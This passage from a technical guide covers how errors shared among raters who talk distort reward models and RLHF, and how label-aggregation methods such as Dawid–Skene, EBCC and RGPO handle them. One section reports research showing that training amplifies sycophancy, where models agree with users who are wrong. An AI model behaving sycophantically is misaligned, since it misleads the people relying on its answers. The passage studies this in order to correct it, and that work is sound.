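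A reward model's own scores are an even weaker check. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had damaged reward models choose the best among increasing numbers of them. A clean reward model then scored the chosen answers. The reward model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, yet the scores it gave its own choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Its scores also correlated more strongly with length than the clean model's did (0.39 compared with 0.16, though Wu used slightly different measures for the two). Even random noise may therefore make a reward model prefer longer answers.

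### What noise-robust training assumes

Several methods train reward models in ways that should tolerate bad labels. Most assume something about the errors that a shared rule would violate.

The method from Bukharin and colleagues, R³M, adds a correction δ to each comparison:

P(winner preferred to loser) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ)

A large δ lets the model fit a surprising label as an outlier without changing the rewards. A penalty on the total size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero. On two human-labelled datasets, the method treated 1.2% of dialogue labels and 10.8% of summarisation labels as outliers. The language models it produced had win rates against the original model of 64% on dialogue and 62% on summarisation, compared with 60% and 58% for standard direct preference optimization.

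The theoretical guarantee requires the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. The bound on the reward model's error includes a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of bad labels and n is the total number of labels. If a rule of thumb changes 15% of labels, it changes 4,500 of 30,000, or 45,000 of 300,000. In both cases s/n is 0.15, so collecting more data doesn't shrink that term.

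If most labels already follow the rule, R³M can make the result worse. In the example where 45% of labels are for A, standard fitting gives the longer response, B, an advantage of 0.20, so the labels for A now look surprising. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the method applies a correction to all of them and to none of the labels for B, which increases B's advantage to 0.37.

Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that bad labels are rare. They also criticise earlier methods that assume every label has the same chance of being flipped. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flipping probability ε for each comparison and fits

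(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the true preference matches the label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise argues that noise depends on the comparison, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

FA-DPO estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their rewards are, but by design the estimate stays the same if the two responses are swapped. It can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but not that their mistakes favour the longer response. In the example, the shared rule changed a quarter of the labels that should have been for A and none of those that should have been for B, but FA-DPO would assume the same flipping rate for both.

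The labels alone can't show whether raters share an error. If 45% of the labels favor A, perhaps 45% of people prefer A and nobody made a mistake. Or perhaps 60% prefer A, and a shared rule of thumb shifted 15 percentage points of the labels to B. A method needs information from outside the group of raters to distinguish these cases.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use such information. They combine a small set of trusted human labels with a much larger set of labels from an AI model, which may be biased. Collecting more AI labels reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged. With a practically unlimited supply of AI labels, the best weight for the trusted labels is

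a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the part of their variance that the AI labels can't explain.

The same reasoning works if the biased labels come from a discussion group. Suppose a developer has 100 trusted labels and wants to estimate the share of people who prefer A, which is 60%. If the group's labels are off by 15 points and don't help to predict individual trusted labels, the trusted labels should get about 90% of the weight. If the group's labels are off by only 1 point, the trusted labels should get 4%. The developer must also estimate the bias from the trusted labels. If those labels come from people in the same chat room, they will share the group's bias and the method won't correct it.

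### How policy optimisation amplifies a shared error

A small error in the labels can become a large one in the finished language model, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Suppose the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength λ. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

exp(reward gap / λ)

Suppose the original model writes short and long answers equally often, the reward depends only on length, and λ is 0.1. A reward model fitted to people's true preferences has a gap of 0.41 and produces a policy that writes short answers 98% of the time. With 15% random slips, the figure falls to 94%. With the shared rule, the policy writes *long* answers 88% of the time, although only 55% of the labels favoured them.

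In this example, a developer could offset the effect of random slips by lowering λ to 0.07, but with the shared rule, lowering λ would produce even more long answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that training makes any behaviour more common if the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(reward / λ) among the original model's answers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If the penalty is strong, so that training changes the policy only slightly, agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers have higher average rewards than answers that correct the user.

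They also trace this difference in reward back to the labels, using comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Each comparison has a log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, the reward favours agreement when the average of these log-odds is positive.

A few comparisons with overwhelming preferences can outweigh many with slight ones, so the reward may not favour the kind of answer that raters prefer in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time on nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time on the tenth. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer is then −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

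This analysis assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels wouldn't remove the bias it describes. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but it is relevant to datasets built from users' votes, such as Arena's.

To test the amplification, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they used a reward model to select the best of several new answers, sycophancy on those prompts increased with the number of answers, and on the other prompts it decreased.

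This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever bias a reward model has, but weaker evidence about where the bias came from, because the experiment didn't include an analysis of the raters' labels.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than in the original model. A developer could use a similar penalty against a shared preference for length, but would first have to know that length was the problem.

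Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same reasoning to their hypothesis that stress makes raters favor soothing answers. If stress raises the preference for a soothing answer from 50% to 53%, as in their illustration, the fitted reward gap changes by about 0.12. With λ at 0.1, the policy's odds of giving the soothing answer would be 3.3 times as high.

Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found little direct evidence about raters who compare responses. They also acknowledge that a company might train a model to sound warm on purpose.

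Their hypothesis makes two testable predictions. Raters who have seen more distressing material should have a stronger preference for unconditional reassurance, though only a company with its raters' records could check this. A model's soothing style should also appear mostly on prompts about distress or loneliness and rarely on neutral ones, which outsiders can check.

Labels with dates and rater IDs would allow a more direct test. If the hypothesis is right, raters' choices should drift during a working session, and many raters should change at about the same time when their conditions change. The hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for changes in topics, AI models and guidelines. An analyst could look for the same pattern after someone posts a rule of thumb in a chat room, by comparing raters who saw it with those who didn't.

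## Collecting and combining labels from raters who talk

A developer still planning a project can decide when raters talk and to whom, and can keep the records needed to measure the effect of talking. The procedure below is for labels that should follow written guidelines. If the labels are meant to capture a population's preference, raters should learn how the task works but shouldn't discuss which response is better.

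### A collection procedure

1. Train raters on practice comparisons that won't enter the dataset, and let them discuss these freely. In OpenAI's 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early raters before drafting the instructions. New raters then practised on a shared set, and for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The cost is paid time that produces no training labels. Without practice, each rater may misread the instructions in a different way.
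2. Divide the raters into groups with separate chat rooms, and assign comparisons to groups at random. Supervisors will have to answer some questions several times, and a good explanation in one room won't reach the others. But with a single room, one mistaken rule can reach every rater, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.
3. Make raters record a private label before they open any discussion of a comparison. This takes seconds, although a confused rater has to guess, so the form should let raters mark a label as unsure. Without private labels, nobody can tell how noisy the labels were before raters talked, or who changed their mind.
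4. Allow discussion afterwards, mainly where private labels differ or a rater was unsure. If pairs of raters in the 40-rater project spent two minutes on each of their 800 disagreements, this would take about 53 hours of paid time. At two minutes each, the 36,000 labels take 1,200 hours. Banning discussion saves that time but loses any corrections the raters would have made.
5. Store the private label, the final label and any reviewer's change as separate entries, each with the rater, the group and the time. Storage is cheap, but these records can expose individual raters, so the developer should use code names and restrict access. Overwriting the private labels would undo step 3.
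6. Let raters discuss the guidelines more freely than live comparisons, and have researchers answer questions in writing, with a date, to every group at once. This takes researchers' time and delays some answers. Without it, raters will settle unclear points on their own, perhaps differently in each room.
7. Reserve some raters who belong to no group for evaluation. Three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons would add 3,000 labels, or about 8%, to the project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an account of training reward models, estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per labelled pair, which would make this $300 to $2,100 plus the expense of recruiting separate people. If the evaluation labels come from the training raters, a reward model can score well by repeating their mistakes.

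Discussing guidelines can spread a mistaken rule, but written answers make this risk manageable. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the developer can find the labels raters recorded after it and collect them again. When a rule spreads informally, nobody knows which labels to replace.

Talk also calibrates raters, bringing their standards closer to the one the developer intended. Suppose calibration cuts label noise from 20% to 15%. A majority of three raters with independent errors would then be right 93.9% of the time instead of 89.6%. If talk also correlates their errors, that gain shrinks, and it disappears once the correlation ρ reaches about 0.16 (assuming no third-order correlation). With one label per comparison, the lower noise helps at any ρ, unless the remaining errors mostly favour the same kind of response.

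Gold items can show whether to train on private or final labels. If the final labels are more accurate in every group, the developer can train on them and use the private labels to measure noise.

Raters' standards may also drift during a project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between reference summaries and one model's summaries in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each kind. These rates stayed roughly constant. A developer could track them separately for each group of raters and read the chat messages of any group whose rates suddenly changed.

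### The Dawid–Skene model

When several raters label the same comparison, a majority vote gives them equal weight. Many projects instead estimate each rater's accuracy and give accurate raters more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response.

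In their model, each comparison has a hidden target answer. Each rater has one probability of choosing A when A is the target and another when B is. Given the target, the raters' labels are independent, so

P(labels) = π × Πⱼ Pⱼ(label | target A) + (1 − π) × Πⱼ Pⱼ(label | target B)

Here π is the share of comparisons whose target is A, and Πⱼ means multiplying over all raters j who labelled the comparison. Neither the targets nor the raters' accuracies are known, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them in turn:

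1. Start with a guess about each target answer, such as the share of raters who chose A.
2. Estimate π and each rater's accuracy from those guesses. A comparison with an 80% chance of having target A counts as 0.8 of an A comparison and 0.2 of a B comparison.
3. Use the new accuracies to recalculate the probability of each target answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, suppose that a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose B, and both targets are equally common. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)² = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being the target even though B got more votes.

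Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

### How copied labels mislead the model

Suppose five raters label every comparison. Three always agree with each other, and their shared label is right 65% of the time. The other two work independently and are each right 80% of the time.

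The three copying raters always form a majority. If EM starts from the majority's answers, these raters match them every time, so their estimated accuracy is 100%. An independent rater matches the copied view only 59% of the time (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2), so that rater's estimated accuracy is 59%. The next round changes nothing, because the model treats every answer from a rater with 100% estimated accuracy as correct.

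EM reaches the same result even if it starts from the true accuracies. If three raters each erred independently 35% of the time, they would often disagree. These three never do, so under the model, it is much more likely that they are always right.

| Method | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| Majority of all five | 65% |
| Dawid–Skene | 65% |
| The two independent raters, with a coin toss for ties | 80% |
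| Majority, with the copied view as one vote | 84.8% |

In the last row, the two independent raters are both right on 64% of comparisons and disagree on 32%. When they disagree, the copied label determines the result, so the combined labels have an accuracy of 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.65, or 84.8%. With the copied labels merged into one, Dawid–Skene also recovers the raters' true accuracies of 65%, 80% and 80%.

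*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a more extreme case. The software it presents combines labels from hand-written rules instead of people. If five rules always vote alike and are right 50% of the time, and five independent rules are right 99% of the time, a model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the first group's accuracy at 100% and the second group's at 50%.

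*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested collusion by adding simulated workers to real datasets. The colluders all gave the same randomly chosen label on each task, and accuracy fell on every dataset as their number grew. The paper's correction for observation bias improved majority voting, Dawid–Skene and a related method. However, these colluders were unusual because they answered every task, and raters who copy each other while doing a normal amount of work would be harder to correct for.

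A developer who suspects copying but can't prove it can merge the suspected raters' labels as a precaution, and will lose fairly little accuracy if the raters were actually independent. For example, if five independent raters are each right 75% of the time, replacing three of their labels with the majority of those three lowers the accuracy of the final vote from 89.6% to 87.9%.

### EBCC

Li and colleagues designed enhanced Bayesian classifier combination (EBCC) to allow for correlated labels. It divides the comparisons that share a target answer into hidden subtypes, and each rater has a separate accuracy for each subtype. For target A, the probability of a set of labels is

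P(labels | target A) = Σₘ wₘ × Πⱼ Pⱼ(label | target A, subtype m)

where wₘ is the share of such comparisons in subtype m, and Σₘ adds up the subtypes. Labels are independent within a subtype but can be correlated overall.

For example, suppose the better response is also the longer one in 70% of comparisons, and each of three raters is right on 95% of these. In the other 30%, the better response is shorter and each rater is right only 45% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy is 80%. When all three agree, Dawid–Skene gives their answer a 98.5% chance of being right. A model with the two subtypes gives it 92.6%, because it accounts for the raters' tendency to fail together when the better response is shorter.

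EBCC estimates the target answers, subtypes and accuracies with a mean-field variational method. Like EM, this method updates one set of unknowns at a time, but it estimates a probability distribution for each unknown, whereas EM finds a single best value for the accuracies. With two subtypes per answer and 40 raters, EBCC estimates 160 accuracies, while modeling correlations directly would require 780, one for each pair of raters. Li and colleagues also designed EBCC to handle missing labels and large numbers of raters, which had caused problems for earlier correlation models.

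EBCC had the highest average accuracy on Li and colleagues' 17 datasets, but its advantage over methods that assume independence can be small. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested EBCC on 13 datasets in *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information*. On tweets about companies, EBCC was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 96.0% for a similar method that assumes independence and 93.2% for majority voting. Nearly all of the improvement over majority voting on those tweets therefore came without modelling correlation.

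EBCC may also fail to detect copying. It can describe the three copying raters exactly, with one subtype where they are always right and another where they are always wrong. But the labels fit equally well if the copied view is always right and the independent raters are accurate on one subtype and usually wrong on the other. EBCC's result depends on its prior assumptions and starting point. The developer needs gold items, or a record of who talked to whom, to tell which explanation is correct.

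### Newer methods for correlated labels

Wu and colleagues used a neural network that links workers to the tasks they labelled and learns hidden connections between workers. It was more accurate than EBCC on seven of the 13 datasets, equal on one and slightly worse on five. However, the network has to be trained on some known answers, and in the main comparison it had them for a fifth of each dataset.

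Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give every pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote together. If those numbers are the same whichever answer is right, the best verdict is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the correlation. If they differ, agreement between particular judges is itself evidence about the answer. With six AI judges, the more flexible version was right more often than a weighted vote that assumed independence:

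| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Flexible correlation model |
|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 61% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a method assuming independent judges can keep mislabeling a fixed share of items no matter how many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance.

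Six judges who label everything form only 15 pairs, and each pair shares many items. In the 40-rater project, an average pair shares fewer than four comparisons, so the same model would have far too little data. A developer could instead estimate one correlation for pairs in the same group and another for pairs in different groups. Ratner and colleagues select only the strongest correlations. In one of their tests, including too many made the model overfit and worsened the results.

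*Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* estimates which workers copy from whom. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that copying between one pair of workers is independent of copying between any other pair. That assumption would fail in a chat room, where many people can copy the same message.

### Does reliability-aware alignment still assume independence?

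Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use Dawid–Skene in language-model training. Their method, RGPO, estimates how reliable each rater is and which response is truly preferred, and drops comparisons it judges to be ties. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

RGPO still assumes independence. Its likelihood multiplies the raters' label probabilities together once the true preference is fixed, exactly as Dawid and Skene did.

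In the five-rater example, it would therefore treat the copying raters as the most reliable. On a quarter of comparisons, both independent raters reject the copied view, which is right in only about 10% of those cases. RGPO would still train on the copied view in those cases, with about 65% of the weight it gives to unanimous comparisons at the scaling Huang and colleagues used in their main test.

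RGPO did improve results on real data, where raters' errors may be less strongly correlated. Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model won 46.6% of comparisons with RGPO, up from 43.7% with ordinary direct preference optimization. The share of comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%, so part of the benefit may come from leaving out doubtful cases. These experiments didn't test whether RGPO can handle raters who influence one another.

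*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need several labels per comparison. It multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a trust value for each rater. A value near zero gives the rater's labels almost no weight, and a negative value reverses them. In simulations where most raters were reliable, the method correctly identified which way to read the labels about 99% of the time.

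It also treats labels as independent and depends on most raters being reliable. If most raters had picked up the same mistaken rule, the method could treat them as reliable and reverse the labels of the few who judged correctly.

### Filtering labels

Giving doubtful labels less weight is often safer than deleting them. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter labels generally hurt the reward model's accuracy. Raters had recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

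If errors are random and true preferences are close to even, a label that is right with probability p carries (2p − 1)² times as much information as an error-free label. That is 49% at 85% accuracy and 4% at 60%. Even weak labels therefore have some value if the developer weights labels by their accuracy. With equal weights, adding a few weaker labels to a set that is 85% accurate helps only if the weaker ones are right more than 67.5% of the time.

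Other projects have had better results from selecting their data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved performance, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Huang and colleagues removed the least confident labels from MultiPref, which raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 45.2% but slightly lowered the raw win rate on another benchmark.

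These findings don't necessarily conflict. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters and kept in close contact with them, so even the low-confidence labels probably contained useful information. Before deleting such labels, a developer can check whether they are useful by measuring accuracy on gold items at each confidence level.

### How to spend a fixed budget

A developer with money for 36,000 labels can spend it on more comparisons, more labels per comparison or more separation between groups. The table assumes 40 raters who are each right 83.9% of the time, with ρ at 0.2 within groups and zero between them. It also assumes that each group settles on its own rate of choosing the longer response, and that these rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across groups. The third column uses the (2p − 1)² formula.

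| Design | Accuracy of the label or majority | Equivalent error-free labels | Standard error of the share choosing the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 comparisons, one label each, four groups | 83.9% | 16,600 | 2.5 points |
| 12,000 comparisons, three labels each from the same group, four groups | 87.6% | 6,800 | 2.5 points |
| 12,000 comparisons, three labels each from different groups, four groups | 93.1% | 8,900 | 2.5 points |
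| 36,000 comparisons, one label each, 20 groups | 83.9% | 16,600 | 1.1 points |

Collecting extra labels per comparison makes each verdict more accurate but leaves the developer with less information overall. Only adding more groups of raters reduces the uncertainty that comes from habits shared within a group, and even that won't help if a mistake in the guidelines affects every group.

Research on other labelling tasks also favours spreading labels out. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested how often repeated human evaluations rank systems in the same order. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading labels evenly worked better in all 15 budget comparisons, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14. On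 three datasets of emotion labels, a second extra label improved predictions only about a third to two fifths as much as the first.

Neither paper tested raters who talk. But *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many examples each one labels. The same reasoning applies to a fixed number of discussion groups if talking gives the members of each group the same labeling habits.

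For training data, one label on most comparisons is therefore a sensible default. Stiennon and colleagues usually did this to cover as many comparisons as possible. To measure noise and correlation, the developer still needs some comparisons labeled by more than one rater, including pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. Extra labels per comparison make most sense for the evaluation set, where a wrong verdict can lead the developer to choose a worse model, and for projects with few suitable prompts.

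Dividing raters among 20 chat rooms may be much cheaper than hiring 20 separate teams. But if the same supervisor runs every room, or raters also meet on a public forum, the developer may have fewer than 20 independent groups.

### Honest error bars

Group-level resampling, also known as the cluster bootstrap, gives standard errors that allow for habits shared within groups:

1. Draw as many groups as the project has, at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some groups will appear twice or more and others not at all.
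2. Combine all the labels from the groups drawn, counting a group's labels twice if it appears twice.
3. Recalculate the result of interest, such as the share of raters who chose the longer response.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

Suppose eight groups of equal size choose the longer response 52%, 55%, 57%, 59%, 61%, 63%, 65% and 68% of the time, for an average of 60%. Resampling their 30,000 labels individually gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, while resampling whole groups gives 1.8. The group figure is still slightly too low, because the bootstrap underestimates variation when there are few groups. The usual correction raises it to 1.9, and with only eight groups the 95% interval should extend 2.36 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The resulting interval is about 55.6% to 64.4%, compared with 59.4% to 60.6%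 from resampling individual labels.

Retraining a reward model 1,000 times is rarely practical. A cheaper method, the jackknife, trains it once without each group and measures how much the result changes:

standard error = √[(G − 1)/G × Σ(result without group g − average of these results)²]

With G = 8 groups, this takes eight training runs. For the average above, it also gives 1.9 points.

Both methods assume that the groups are independent. If a rule has spread to all of them, the groups will look alike and the error bars will be too narrow. The methods also treat the set of comparisons as fixed, so a developer who wants to generalise to new prompts needs to resample prompts as well.

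### What a dataset's documentation should report

Outsiders can't do much of this analysis unless the published dataset records who gave each label. HelpSteer2 has no annotator IDs, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a substitute. They found systematic differences between positions, but acknowledge that the substitution may make their reliability estimates noisier. If different people fill the same position on different comparisons, the estimate for that position doesn't describe any one person.

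*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives some useful details about its labelling. Fewer than 20 trained annotators took part, including some of the paper's authors, and each pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes. To judge whether talk affected the labels, readers also need to know:

- what the target answer was, with dated copies of the instructions and of researchers' answers to raters' questions;
- how many raters, employers and discussion groups took part, with a code name for the rater and group behind every label;
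- who could talk to whom, through which channels, and whether they could do so before recording a label;
- how the developer assigned comparisons to raters, and how many comparisons received one, two or more labels;
- the private label, the final label and any reviewer's change, with times;
- agreement among private labels before filtering, both within and between groups;
- label noise and ρ on gold items, with the number of items and the source of their answers;
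- which labels the developer removed or combined, and by what rule;
- whether the evaluation raters had any contact with the training raters;
- whether the error bars treat labels, raters or groups as the independent units.

Publishing all of this could reveal who the raters were, especially in small groups. A developer can give dates instead of exact times, withhold chat messages, and combine agreement rates for groups too small to identify safely into a larger total. If even group code names would be risky, the developer can calculate the group-level error bars privately and publish those.
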